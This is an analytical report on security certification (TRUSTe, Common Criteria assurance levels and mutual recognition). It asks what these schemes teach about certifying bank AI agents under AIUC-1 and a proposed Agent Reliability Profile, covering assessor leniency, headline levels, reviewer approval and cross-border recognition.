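Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The result held after controlling for popularity and type of site, and when the comparison included only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Edelman attributes it to adverse selection, because a seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites that could not otherwise earn visitors' trust. Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

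TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still send its users hundreds of e-mails. TRUSTe could fairly have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for behavior that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges the mismatch but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Common Criteria has a similar problem with buyers who see a certificate and do not read the Security Target.

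A certifier that takes money from the companies it certifies can evidently still be strict. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but its members did no worse than other sites and possibly better (with so few sites, the difference is not statistically significant). It examined applicants more closely and required membership in a local Better Business Bureau. But it did not manage to grow while being strict. It had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the program to new applicants.

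### Who checks the checkers of agents?

AIUC-1, the agent standard with certificates already on the market, divides the work differently from the Common Criteria. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, says that accredited outside auditors currently assess the applicant's controls, while AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

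An applicant can choose its auditor but cannot shop around for easier technical tests, because they all come from AIUC. But no government body reviews AIUC's decisions, so much depends on the incentives of a company that also wrote the standard and helps applicants prepare.

AIUC also appears to accredit the auditors. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. Sensiba's announcement of its provisional accreditation lists five other firms, including BDO and Grant Thornton. Sensiba received that status while a "witness audit" was under way, and full accreditation was to follow once the audit met AIUC-1's standards. Sensiba says there that ANAB, a separate accreditation body, authorized it to certify companies under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but it names no such body for AIUC-1.

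Watching an auditor at work is a sensible test of competence, but the Gujarat results suggest that it will not be enough. An auditor who performs well under observation may behave differently when a valuable client wants a quick answer.

AIUC's interest in insurance could help, because an insurer that pays when a certified agent causes a loss has a strong reason to want accurate tests. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, is a precedent: it started out testing fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. But the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear. A company that earned fees on each certificate and policy while other insurers paid the claims would have more reason to sell more of them than to turn applicants away. A link to insurance also doesn't guarantee good requirements. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the Underwriters Laboratories standard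 for high-security locks tested resistance to picking but not to "bumping", a technique that opened most such locks on the market.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in the spread of third-party assurance and says that banks should be free to use equivalent methods. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC itself, since an error in its technical tests could affect every certificate it issues.

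KPMG holds an AIUC-1 certificate for its own product, which raises a milder concern. Large accounting firms build agents, advise clients on them and sell assurance. If such a firm audited agents for AIUC-1 while holding an AIUC-1 certificate, it would have a stake in the reputation of the scheme it was supposed to apply strictly. KPMG is not among the six auditors in Sensiba's announcement, so it does not appear to have approved its own work.

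MLCommons has no comparable insurance interest, but the group behind the ARP includes banks, and assessors would test those banks' agents. The independence rules for Level 3 assessors have not been settled. Unless they require a different arrangement, each bank will presumably choose and pay its own assessor.

Two features of the design reduce the opportunity for leniency. A Level 3 assessor repeats the bank's own Level 2 tests, and the declared scope fixes the failure thresholds. Hsu and colleagues also want records good enough for someone else to reconstruct each run. Someone still has to decide how inventive the hostile instructions should be and how often to repeat a scenario. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of runs has about a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, so an assessor could help a client by stopping early.

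The bank's own exposure also matters, so the same bank could want a strict assessor for one agent and a lenient one for another. Anderson and Fuloria were more optimistic about certification for industrial control systems, because plant owners bought the equipment, understood it and bore the losses if it failed. A bank that wants to know whether its payment agent will send money to the wrong account is in a similar position and should want a strict assessor. It has less reason to want one when it mainly needs a report for a regulator or business partner, or when customers would bear much of the loss.

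### Which remedies would work?

| Remedy | What it would change | Main difficulty for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The bank could no longer reward a lenient assessor with repeat business | There may be few assessors with the right expertise and no conflict |
| Fixed fees from a common pool | Assessors could not win work by cutting the price and the testing | Someone has to set fees for very different deployments |
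| A registry that re-tests a sample | A lenient assessor would risk exposure | The registry needs access to the bank's systems before the agent changes |
| Liability for assessors | Assessors would bear some of the cost of their mistakes | Courts would have to separate a careless assessment from bad luck |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the first three remedies depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee does not cover the work. Raising the fee without checks encourages side payments. Checks alone are weak if the factory still chooses its auditor, because auditors known for leniency still attract clients. The researchers funded their trial with research money, so a permanent system would also need a levy on the companies that need audits.

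Re-testing would need a large penalty to deter lenient reports. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $100,000 to the assessor, the registry re-tests one assessment in five, and a re-test exposes leniency half the time. The assessor then has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, so the penalty has to exceed $1 million to outweigh the gain. Losing accreditation could easily cost a large firm that much, but the threat deters leniency only if the accreditor is willing to withdraw it.

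Re-tests of agents would also produce false alarms. If an agent fails 2% of the time, a careful assessor may see no failures and the registry's re-test may find two. The registry should therefore look for a pattern across many assessments by the same firm. The researchers in Gujarat similarly based auditors' pay on the average gap across several pollutants instead of a single reading.

One advantage of liability is that nobody has to run a registry. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for negligence in the worst cases, but notes that they are unlikely to volunteer for it. TRUSTe's terms even prohibited users from relying on its certifications. But making the wrong party liable can destroy a market. European law presumed that signatures made with certified electronic devices were valid. According to Anderson and Fuloria, this exposed a device's owner to unlimited claims for signatures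 the owner might never have made. Businesses and consumers declined to buy the devices.

The researchers who examined the PIN terminals proposed instead that certification bodies pay outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability they find in a product certified at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. A careless laboratory would then cost the certification body money. This would suit agents that the public can reach, such as a bank's customer-service agent, but it would not work for an internal agent unless the bank gave outsiders a realistic copy to attack.

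The most practical arrangement for Level 3 is probably to assign one of a few qualified assessors at random, set the fee in advance, and have a body that can withdraw accreditation carry out re-tests. Banks will resist random assignment, partly because of a legitimate concern that assessors would see confidential systems. If banks still choose their own assessors, a registry should at least publish each assessor's results and re-test enough agents to compare assessors fairly.

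Without such checks, lenient assessors will probably use easy hostile scenarios and repeat tests too few times, since an omitted test would be much easier to notice. Regulators could check for leniency by giving several assessors the same agent in the same reference environment. If the assessors with the most clients consistently found the fewest failures, that would be more direct evidence that vendors shop for lenient labs than critics of the Common Criteria have offered.

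## What happens to assurance levels when buyers ask for a number?

A buyer who never opens a Security Target can still compare two certificates by their Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). If enough buyers do this, a vendor can look better either by paying for a deeper examination or by claiming less, so that the deeper examination covers fewer functions and costs less. The published figures show that the same level can cover very different claims, but they do not show that levels have risen generally.

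### Two file servers

Consider two hypothetical file servers, neither of which follows a Protection Profile.

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL2 | EAL4 |
| Login and access to files | Claimed | Claimed |
| Audit log | Claimed | Claimed |
| Encrypted connections | Claimed | Left to the environment, with the network assumed safe |
| Remote administration | Claimed | Excluded |
| Software updates | Claimed | Excluded |
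| Source code | Not part of the evidence | Part of the evidence |
| Vulnerability analysis | Basic | Harder |

A company whose staff connect over the internet would learn more from Server A's certificate, because Server B's evaluators never examined the connection. A company with an isolated network that cares only about who can open which file would get better evidence from Server B's. If both servers made the same claims, the higher level would be better, as Sun and colleagues point out. A tender that requires "EAL4 or above" without naming a profile favors Server B in every case.

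Real certificates can have the same problem. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe a network camera whose certification report ruled out any attacker on the camera's local network. They infer that the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network interface. They also mention what they call anecdotal evidence that vendors deliberately narrow the boundary to avoid fixing weaknesses.

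Differences in scope are better documented than the motives behind them. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014) counted the functional requirements claimed by databases and operating systems at EAL4 and EAL4+. The counts differed hugely among products that followed no profile, and considerably even among those that followed one. A count is a crude measure, since one requirement can matter more than ten others, but a buyer could not have assumed that two databases at EAL4+ had passed similar tests. On average, only 14% of the certified products in the study conformed to a profile.

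### Have the levels inflated?

Assurance levels would be inflated if the same kinds of product earned higher levels over time without an equal gain in what the certificates establish. The most detailed recent figures come from *CC Statistics 2024*, which the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec compiled from certificates on official websites.

| Level | Share, 2020–2024 | Products in 2024 | Share, 2024 |
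|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 20% | 48 | 13% |
| EAL4 | 21% | 61 | 16% |
| EAL5 | 18% | 75 | 20% |
| EAL6 | 9% | 49 | 13% |
| EAL7 | Under 1% | 1 | Under 1% |
| Profile with no level | 32% | 148 | 39% |

The share of certificates at EAL4 or above hardly changed, from 48% over the five years to 49% in 2024. Within that group, products shifted from EAL4 toward EAL5 and EAL6. The share at lower levels fell, while the share with no level rose.

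This makes it easy to see a rise in assurance levels where there is none. Among certificates that have a level, the share at EAL4 or above rises from 71% over the five years to 79% in 2024, mostly because low-level certificates dropped out of the count. Averages have a similar weakness. The code in sec-certs' *Temporal trends in the CC ecosystem* averages only over certificates with a recorded level, so the result depends on how the dataset labels the others.

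Older figures do not settle whether the share of certified products at EAL4 or above rose modestly over the decade or not at all. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that close to 40% of certified products were at EAL4+ alone, so the share at EAL4 or above must have been higher. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certificates refer to one another, reports that half of active certificates are at EAL4 or above. jtsec's *CC Cert Stats 2019* lists 151 of 368 products (41%) at those levels, but the laboratory's later report gives a total of only 308 for 2019, which makes that percentage doubtful.

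The "plus" in labels such as EAL4+ makes comparison harder still, because it can stand for a procedure for handling reported flaws or for a vulnerability analysis as demanding as the one at EAL6. jtsec counts EAL4 and EAL4+ together, while the sec-certs code uses a 14-point scale on which the steps from EAL4 to EAL4+ and from EAL4+ to EAL5 are equal. EAL4+ was the most common level among certified products in December 2021, according to Sun and colleagues, so this ambiguity affects a large part of the data.

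Most certificates at high assurance levels are for chips and smart cards, which make up 32.8% of all certificates on sec-certs' statistics page, *Common Criteria*. In 2024, France, the Netherlands and Germany, whose schemes specialize in these products, issued 171 of the 186 certificates at EAL4 or above, including all 49 at EAL6. In Europe, 43% of the products certified under a profile used the security chip profile.

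Chip makers have good reasons to go this high. A thief can take a bank card home and spend as long as they like attacking it, so deep examination is worth more for the card than for a printer in a locked office. A chip also has a fairly clear boundary, and evaluators can reuse parts of its evaluation for other chips in the same product family.

Vendors often do not choose the assurance level themselves. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that European profiles specify assurance levels, and Sun and colleagues found that EAL4+ was the most common level among profiles, at 33.5%. A chip that reaches EAL5+ under the same profile as its competitors has not done so by claiming less than they do.

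In 2024, 34 of the 48 products were at EAL2 and very few were at EAL3. One likely reason is that the international arrangement recognizes a certificate at EAL3 or higher only as equivalent to EAL2, unless it follows a collaborative profile (Common Criteria Portal, *Certified Products*). For many vendors, EAL3 therefore costs more and opens no additional markets.

The remaining criticism about inflation applies mainly to products without a profile, whose vendors choose both the claim and the level. In 2024 there were 59 such products, or 15% of the total. Cisco's Dutch evaluation at EAL4+ also claimed no profile. Comparing the claims in these products' Security Targets with those for earlier versions would be a good way to test whether claims shrank as levels rose.

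All these figures predate EUCC, the European Union's scheme based on the Common Criteria, which began operating in 2025. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk scheduled for September in Rome, was billed as the first chance to assess its effect.

### Why the US scheme dropped the number

In January 2009, the US scheme's list of products in evaluation still gave each one an EAL. By 2021, according to Sun and colleagues, the scheme certified products only against profiles. None of the 73 American certificates that jtsec counts for 2024 had an EAL, and neither did 31 of Canada's 33. As *SoK* notes, exact conformance to a profile replaced the levels.

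One reason for the change was comparability. With a shared profile, the maker of Server B could not leave encrypted connections to the environment while its competitor had them tested. Profiles that also prescribe the tests make it more likely that two laboratories will do the same work.

The other was cost. Sun and colleagues say evaluation against a profile is generally cheaper because the vendor has less documentation to write. Lipner reports that the US scheme narrowed its evaluations of operating systems for a similar reason.

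Certifying products only as "PP Compliant" removed the grading of evaluation depth. Cisco's American evaluators searched only for "obvious" flaws and did not need the source code. A vendor with unusually careful engineering gets the same result as one that barely passed, and an agency that faces skilled attackers cannot use the certificate to ask for more. The loss matters because Janovsky and colleagues found that higher levels were associated with less severe known vulnerabilities, though not with fewer.

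People also kept using a number after it was dropped. sec-certs assigns EAL1 to a Juniper network product that the US scheme certified in June 2026, and lists it directly below a French smart-card product at EAL4+. The label is defensible, since the assurance requirements in American network profiles are close to those of EAL1. But a reader who compares the two rows is again comparing numbers for claims that have almost nothing in common.

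A scheme can have both comparability and depth. In 2024, 323 products used a profile, and 175 of those also had an assurance level, while the other 148 had none. Chips are the main example of products with both. The combination seems to work best where an industry has agreed on one profile and its customers will pay for a deep examination. Neither condition held very well for ordinary network equipment, so a shallow test of the same functions in every product was probably the better choice there.

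### The lowest of four levels

The Agent Reliability Profile (ARP) has levels too, and buyers will be tempted to read only the headline. Hsu and colleagues allow a bank to have stronger evidence for some axes than for others, for instance because a business partner cares mostly about what the agent is permitted to do. They record the levels for autonomy tier, operational design domain, action classes and control envelope as

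L(P) = (L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

and define the headline level as the smallest of them:

L_headline(P) = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose the agent that sorts money-laundering alerts has levels (3, 1, 3, 2). An independent assessor has verified its autonomy tier and its permissions (level 3), the bank has tested the controls itself (level 2), and the account of the domain comes only from the bank's own documents (level 1). The headline level is the lowest of the four, 1. The average would have been 2.25, and a bank free to advertise its best axis could have claimed 3.

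The rule prevents a bank from buying independent verification only where it is easy and presenting the result as verification of the whole agent. Permissions are probably the easiest axis to verify, since an assessor can compare the agent's credentials with the list of permitted actions. The ARP is stricter than the Common Criteria in this respect because one weak axis limits its headline level, whereas a vendor can turn EAL4 into EAL4+ by meeting one additional requirement.

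The drawback is that the headline does not reflect partial improvements. A bank that moves from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 3, 2) has much better evidence but the same headline. Buyers can still see the full set of levels, but those who filter a list by headline will miss the improvement. Banks will therefore tend to raise all four axes together or leave them all at Level 1.

The minimum also applies only to the quality of the evidence, not the size of the claim. One bank might hold a Level 3 profile for an agent that handles a single laundering pattern among domestic retail customers, while another holds a Level 2 profile for an agent that handles ten patterns in several countries. As with the two file servers, the bank with the smaller claim has the better number. A shared domain template that banks had to match exactly would prevent this, but none exists yet.

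A vendor can also cite the level of the platform its agent runs on. "Runs on a Level 3 platform" could be true of an agent whose own profile is only Level 1.

### When approval is only a reflex

A bank also has reason to declare a lower autonomy tier than its agent has. T2 sounds safer than T3 because a human approves every material action, and calling a T3 agent T2 lets the bank avoid the handoff tests for T3. Those tests measure whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long a person takes to regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

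This is why Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment by how its reviewers behave and count reflexive approval as T3. The evidence includes the approval log, the planted errors, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether the screen showed the affected resource and the action's consequences.

The log is hard to interpret when the agent is usually right. If 98% of its recommendations are correct, a careful analyst rejects only two more in a hundred than a careless one who approves everything. Approval times are also easy to manipulate, because a bank could disable the "approve" button for the first thirty seconds.

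Planted errors are more informative because the bank knows how many there were to find, but collecting enough results is slow. An analyst who reviews 50 alerts a day, one in a hundred of them planted, needs 40 working days to encounter 20 planted errors, while the profile in the draft's example lasts a month at most. The bank could plant more, but this would take up more of the analysts' time and teach them to expect a test. Ten analysts together would encounter 20 planted errors in four days, but the team's average could hide a few careless reviewers.

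Someone also has to decide how obvious the planted errors should be, and a bank that wants to keep its T2 label will prefer obvious ones. Hsu and colleagues also leave open whether catching them predicts how people respond to unusual real cases.

The headline rule helps a little here. A bank cannot reach Level 3 through its settings alone, because an assessor has to verify the tier. This makes a false T2 claim riskier at Level 3 than at Level 1, where only the bank vouches for it. But reviewers may pay closer attention during the assessment than they do three weeks later.

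### Where agent profiles will cluster

Suppose a regulator or a group of large customers starts asking for ARPs at Level 3 without specifying the domain. Most agents will still have Level 1 profiles, because outsiders will never ask about those agents. The profiles that banks show to outsiders will cluster at Level 3, with few at Level 2, much as few products are certified at EAL3 because it costs more than EAL2 and adds little benefit.

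Most Level 3 profiles will describe limited agents. At least two-thirds of the first hundred will probably declare T2 or lower and permit nothing above class A5, which covers reversible changes to internal records. Both worked examples in the draft already meet these limits. Level 3 profiles will also tend to cover narrower domains than Level 1 profiles for the same use case.

The forecast would be wrong if more than a third of those hundred profiles declared T3 or T4, or permitted consequential actions such as closing cases or moving money. It would also be wrong if Level 2 were the most common level among profiles shown to outsiders, which could happen if supervisors accepted a bank's own tests. If domains at Level 3 were as broad as those at Level 1, the incentive to shrink claims would be weaker than the file-server example suggests.

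Many banks may really want a person to approve every action, so a cluster at T2 would not by itself prove that they were misdeclaring their tiers. Unannounced tests between assessments could distinguish between the two explanations. If reviewers at most T2 deployments caught, say, four out of five planted errors that an outsider had designed, the label would be credible.

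## Why did countries narrow their recognition of each other's certificates?

In 2000, thirteen countries agreed to accept one another's Common Criteria certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014, the commitment among members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has covered only certificates at EAL1 or EAL2, or under a collaborative Protection Profile. Officially, members wanted comparable results at a reasonable cost. The higher levels also left a lot to the judgment of laboratories in other countries, which probably contributed to the change.

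### From EAL4 to EAL2

The first recognition agreement was European. After a Council recommendation of April 1995, SOG-IS, a group of senior officials, approved a text in November 1997. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999) replaced it. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed the first arrangement based on the Common Criteria in 1998.

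The *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (CCRA, 2000) took effect on May 23, 2000, and covered EAL1 to EAL4. Its members wanted, among other things, to stop duplicating evaluations. A country could issue certificates or only accept those issued by other countries. A new issuing body needed the consent of every member and had to pass a trial in which existing members observed its work. After that, members were supposed to assess it at least every five years.

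The commitment to recognize other members' certificates was fairly weak from the start. It had no legal force, and a member could leave by giving written notice. A member could also refuse a certificate if the product was meant to protect classified information, or if it could not resolve a dispute with another member. The signatories acknowledged that applying the standard would often require expert judgment, so two competent laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same product.

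Public evidence that some countries applied the standard less strictly than others is limited, although the later reform might suggest that they did. Britain and Germany distrusted the French proposals for digital tachographs, and Larsen and colleagues found in 2006 that the US scheme lacked the money and validators to ensure that its evaluations were uniform. According to *More from the ICCC*, a report by the certification consultancy Corsec, the American official who gave the opening keynote at the 2013 Common Criteria conference said that use of the standard had to become "achievable, repeatable, and testable". That implies it was not repeatable enough at the time, but it does not identify any scheme as lax.

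The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records the dates of the reform. The CCRA's management committee agreed on a vision statement in Paris in September 2012 and agreed in principle on a text a year later. Twenty-six countries ratified it on September 8, 2014. The last countries had confirmed in July that they were ready to sign, and some accounts give that month as the ratification date. Dag Ströman, the Swedish official who chaired the committee, said that without harmonization, vendors might have to certify a product several times against "similar but disparate national requirements".

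Article 2 of the 2014 text, which the Common Criteria Portal reproduces, sets a new scope that covers two kinds of certificate. The first is for products that conform to a collaborative profile "with assurance activities selected from Evaluation Assurance Levels up to and including level 4". An international technical community endorsed by the committee must have developed the profile. The second is for "Evaluation Assurance Levels 1 through 2 and ALC_FLR". ALC_FLR refers to requirements for how the vendor handles reported flaws.

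The 2014 text still allows evaluation activities from EAL4 if several countries have agreed on them in advance for that category of product. A vendor can no longer choose its own claims, have them evaluated at EAL4 and expect every member to accept the result at that level. Cisco's Dutch evaluation is an EAL4 evaluation of claims Cisco chose itself, so other CCRA members would only have to treat a certificate from it as EAL2.

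Members had three years to move to the new rules, and the first collaborative profiles, due in September 2014, came out in February 2015.

### What a country takes on when it accepts foreign certificates

A country that accepts a foreign certificate depends on a laboratory that it did not license and cannot inspect whenever it likes. The risk grows with the number of countries that issue certificates. Suppose each of them has a 95% chance of supervising its laboratories properly in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is about 77% with five issuing countries, the number in 1998, and about 42% with 17, the number in 2013. The real probabilities are unknown. A check every five years would not catch a decline in supervision quickly.

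Recognition also lets vendors choose among national schemes. If every member accepts a certificate equally, a vendor has little commercial reason to choose a strict scheme when a lenient one is cheaper. Vendors choosing among laboratories within one country have a similar incentive, but no single government can correct the problem across countries. A scheme that raises its standards alone may lose its vendors and still have to accept the certificates they earn elsewhere.

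It is unclear how often vendors have done this. Chip makers have a good reason to go to France, the Netherlands or Germany, whose schemes specialize in chips. A vendor may also prefer a scheme that works in its own language or has reviewers available. It would help to compare how often serious flaws later turned up in similar products certified by different countries.

Collaborative profiles reduce both problems because the tests are written down and several governments have approved them. A Swedish official can read the test for failed logins and know roughly what a laboratory in Malaysia did. The search for unknown flaws still depends on the laboratory, but EAL2 requires less of it than EAL4 does. So the members kept recognizing the work they could most easily check from a distance.

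Governments that buy products for national security have another reason for caution. A foreign laboratory's mistake could expose their secrets while doing little harm to the foreign government. The CCRA's members acknowledged this risk in 2000 by including an exception for classified information, before any of them had narrowed the levels they recognized.

### The American list

For national security purchases, NIAP now generally refuses products evaluated outside its own profiles, but this did not happen all at once. By January 2009, according to an archived NIAP page, NIAP had stopped posting products certified abroad and was directing buyers to the international portal. The United States still recognized foreign certificates up to EAL4 at the time, so this mostly changed where buyers had to look.

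In June 2013, a revised policy, CNSSP 11, replaced NSTISSP 11 as the purchasing rule for national security systems. It required products to be on NIAP's Product Compliant List. Corsec reported that NIAP counted everything on the international portal as part of that list and had no plans to stop, which suggests that the policy did not exclude products with foreign certificates.

The rule now depends mainly on the profile. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) states that all commercial IT products acquired for national security systems must comply with NIAP's requirements, and *SoK* describes certification against NIAP's profiles as the condition for entering that market. NSA's *CSfC Components List*, which covers commercial products that agencies may combine to protect classified data, allows a vendor to use a foreign laboratory. The vendor must still build the product to a US-approved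 profile, and NIAP must list the product before NSA will add it to its own list.

A foreign laboratory can therefore do the testing, but the United States decides what it must test. A Dutch EAL4+ certificate without a profile would not be enough, even though the Dutch evaluators may have examined the product more deeply. The rule is reasonable for an agency that wants to compare firewalls, but a vendor that has already paid for the Dutch evaluation has to pay for a second one.

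### The British exit

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stopped issuing certificates on October 1, 2019, but continued to recognize those of other countries. The NCSC explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole, and that British buyers and developers had shown limited demand. It did not complain about foreign certificates, and its decision made Britain wholly dependent on foreign schemes for new ones.

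Two other countries left or stopped issuing certificates because of the effort involved. Singapore withdrew from the CCRA in June 2015 because it could not staff the program adequately. It rejoined a year later, at first only accepting certificates, and began issuing them in January 2019. New Zealand stopped being an issuer in October 2021 to reflect its small share of the joint work with Australia.

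### Does recognition depend on alliances?

The political scientist Jan Kallberg argued in *Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik* (2012) that the arrangement relied too heavily on trust between states. Nobody controlled how a vendor made a product after certification, and the arrangement had no permanent staff to monitor compliance. Kallberg doubted that trust in certificates would last when the issuing countries' interests diverged.

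The arrangement's membership is evidence against a strong version of this argument. The 2014 signatories included both India and Pakistan, and both Greece and Turkey. In August 2025 the Common Criteria Portal listed 36 participants, ten more than in 2014. Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus had joined that summer. The ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026) announced another signing for September 29, 2026.

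However, nearly all of the growth came from countries that only accept certificates. The number of issuing countries rose from 17 in September 2013 to 18 in March 2023. Accepting certificates requires little of a government, especially when it can make exceptions for classified systems, so joining is weak evidence of trust. China and Russia, whose inclusion would be a harder test of Kallberg's argument, are not members.

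The arrangement still saves vendors money. According to NIAP (2023), a single evaluation often lets a vendor sell a product worldwide. A typical evaluation cost $250,000 in the 2000s, so a vendor that sold to three governments would have saved $500,000 by avoiding two repeats. NIAP has an interest in promoting the arrangement, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the total savings. But vendors would have less reason to help write collaborative profiles if the resulting certificates were useful in only one country.

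Kallberg's argument is more useful for explaining how far recognition can go. Rival countries can agree to accept a basic examination of a printer, but they are much less likely to let each other's laboratories decide what is safe for military secrets.

### Why Europe went further

European countries kept deeper recognition among themselves. SOG-IS (2010), the third version of their agreement, added "technical domains", such as smart cards, in which members could recognize one another's certificates above EAL4 if the issuing scheme had demonstrated the necessary expertise. Deeper recognition was easier for a small group in which several members had strong smart-card industries and laboratories that knew the same attacks.

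The EU has since replaced that voluntary agreement with a law, the Cybersecurity Act. It came into force on June 27, 2019, and was meant to harmonize certification schemes across the EU, according to a UK government consultation document from that year. The first resulting scheme was the EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes it in *EUCC Certification Scheme* as voluntary for vendors and based on the SOG-IS framework. ENISA announced the first accredited bodies in March 2025 and the first certificates, from France, that April.

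EU countries must recognize EUCC certificates, though seeking one is voluntary for vendors. According to atsec, the EU's old national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, so the EUCC is the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition in the EU.

Private companies have also taken on more of the certification work. atsec's certification body may issue certificates at the EUCC's "high" level, up to the equivalent of EAL5, and has approved two of atsec's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany. The laboratories still need accreditation and authorization in their own countries, but other EU members now depend on how well national authorities supervise a company that both tests and certifies.

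The EUCC and the CCRA coexist and share most of their technical basis. The EUCC rules, as amended by the European Commission (2025), require the use of the Common Criteria and its evaluation methodology, and allow certificates under the standard's previous edition until the end of 2027. But the CCRA's participants are national governments, not the EU, so each country has to make its EUCC work fit both systems.

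That work is continuing. At the September 2026 conference in Rome, the ICCC's *Netherlands Update and Oversight on CCRA-Recognised Certification* (2026) was to explain how the Dutch government licenses and supervises certification bodies and laboratories to meet the requirements for coexistence. The ICCC's *Scheme Update of the Italian Certification Body* (2026) was to describe how Italy would run EUCC evaluations and still operate smoothly within the CCRA.

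The sec-certs database lists French EUCC certificates from May and June 2026 beside American ones. One of the French certificates covers smart-card software at EAL5+. Germany has to recognize it in full because it is an EUCC certificate, but under the CCRA Canada would only have to treat it as EAL2 unless it followed a collaborative profile.

### Who could recognize an agent profile?

No government yet issues or formally recognizes Agent Reliability Profiles (ARPs). The candidates differ a good deal across the EU, the United States, Singapore and China.

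| Place | Who could issue profiles | Who could give them official weight | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Accredited private bodies, as under the EUCC | The Commission and financial supervisors | The Cybersecurity Act covers security, and most of an ARP concerns other things |
| United States | Banks and private assessors | Federal banking agencies | No public body does for bank agents what NIAP does for security products |
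| Singapore | Banks and private assessors | The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Its safeguards for agents are neither guidance nor a certification scheme |
| China | Bodies under state supervision | Financial and internet regulators | It has no part in the CCRA, and foreign assessors would probably get little access |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. It could make every member state accept a certificate, as it did with the EUCC, but it would first need a law that covered whether an agent does its job properly. Singapore could probably move fastest because MAS supervises the whole financial sector and already works with banks on agents. In the United States, the most likely first step is informal, with a bank examiner asking fewer questions after reading an ARP.

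China does not belong to the recognition arrangement, but it publishes its own version of the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336. This lets it use much the same method as other countries while deciding for itself which products pass. The same approach seems plausible for AI agents.

Recognition would also work differently for an agent than for a firewall. A vendor can ship the same certified firewall to Berlin and Singapore, but an ARP covers only one deployment in a stated jurisdiction. If a bank in Germany has a Level 3 profile for an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts, its Singapore branch needs its own profile even if MAS fully trusts the German assessor, because the branch has different customers, credentials and reporting rules.

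The German profile could still be useful abroad. A Singaporean bank that does business with the German bank could accept it as evidence about the German agent. The branch in Singapore could reuse tests of anything the two deployments share, such as the platform's limits on what its agents can access, but it would have to repeat the tests that involve local alerts and analysts.

### What a private body can replace

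MLCommons, the consortium behind the ARP, could take over much of the role of the CCRA, which has no legal force or permanent staff. Much of the CCRA's practical value comes from a shared method, a list of members who apply it and a process for admitting new ones. A private body could provide all three, and could withdraw its mark from an assessor without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. Banks in different countries could then accept one another's profiles by contract.

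However, a private body cannot make a regulator accept a profile or give a foreign assessor the right to see confidential customer data. It also lacks the purchasing power of the governments in the CCRA. If MAS rejected a profile signed by an American assessor, MLCommons could offer an explanation and perhaps a re-test, but MAS would still decide whether to accept the profile.

The Financial Stability Board, to which MLCommons addressed its letter on AI, could help with part of this by recommending a common vocabulary or a set of test methods. Its members include authorities from all four places in the table, but each authority chooses how to apply the Board's recommendations.

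### Methods will travel further than certificates

The Common Criteria's history suggests three forecasts for AI agents in the EU, the United States, Singapore and China by the end of 2030. The percentages are rough judgments, and the forecasts exclude recognition between EU countries.

There is perhaps a 70% chance that public authorities in at least two of the four will refer to the same published method for testing agents. Adopting a method commits a government to very little, and even countries outside the CCRA have adopted the Common Criteria. This forecast would be wrong if each regulator wrote its own tests, or if the methods changed too quickly for regulators to cite.

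Recognition of test results is less likely, at about 35%. A financial supervisor in one of the four would have to state publicly that banks may rely on results from an assessor in another without repeating the tests. The first cases will probably involve shared platforms or agents that only read data, where the tests can be fully prescribed and little depends on local customers. A common reference environment would make recognition considerably more likely, because a supervisor could rerun a sample of the tests at home.

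There is only about a 5% chance of a formal arrangement under which a certificate from one of the four satisfies a legal requirement in another. At least one of them would first have to require such certificates, and governments would then have to agree on who supervises the assessors. If it happens, Singapore and the EU are the most likely pair, and the arrangement will probably exclude agents that can move money. An early agreement that included such agents would be strong evidence that the CCRA is a poor guide for AI agents.

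## What is a certificate worth after the product changes?

A Common Criteria certificate covers only one version of a product. When a security patch comes out, an operator must choose between keeping the certified version, with its known flaw, and installing the patch, which produces a version the certificate doesn't cover. Certification schemes can extend a certificate to the changed product, but attackers can exploit the flaw before that happens. This problem will arise more often with AI agents, because their models, tools and permissions all change.

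### The patch dilemma

In *SoK*, Patel calls this class of failure E9, "post-certification drift". Some organizations patch their products and lose conformance, while others stay conformant and leave their products exposed. Organizations often face this choice, since 59% of the known vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products became public after the certification date.

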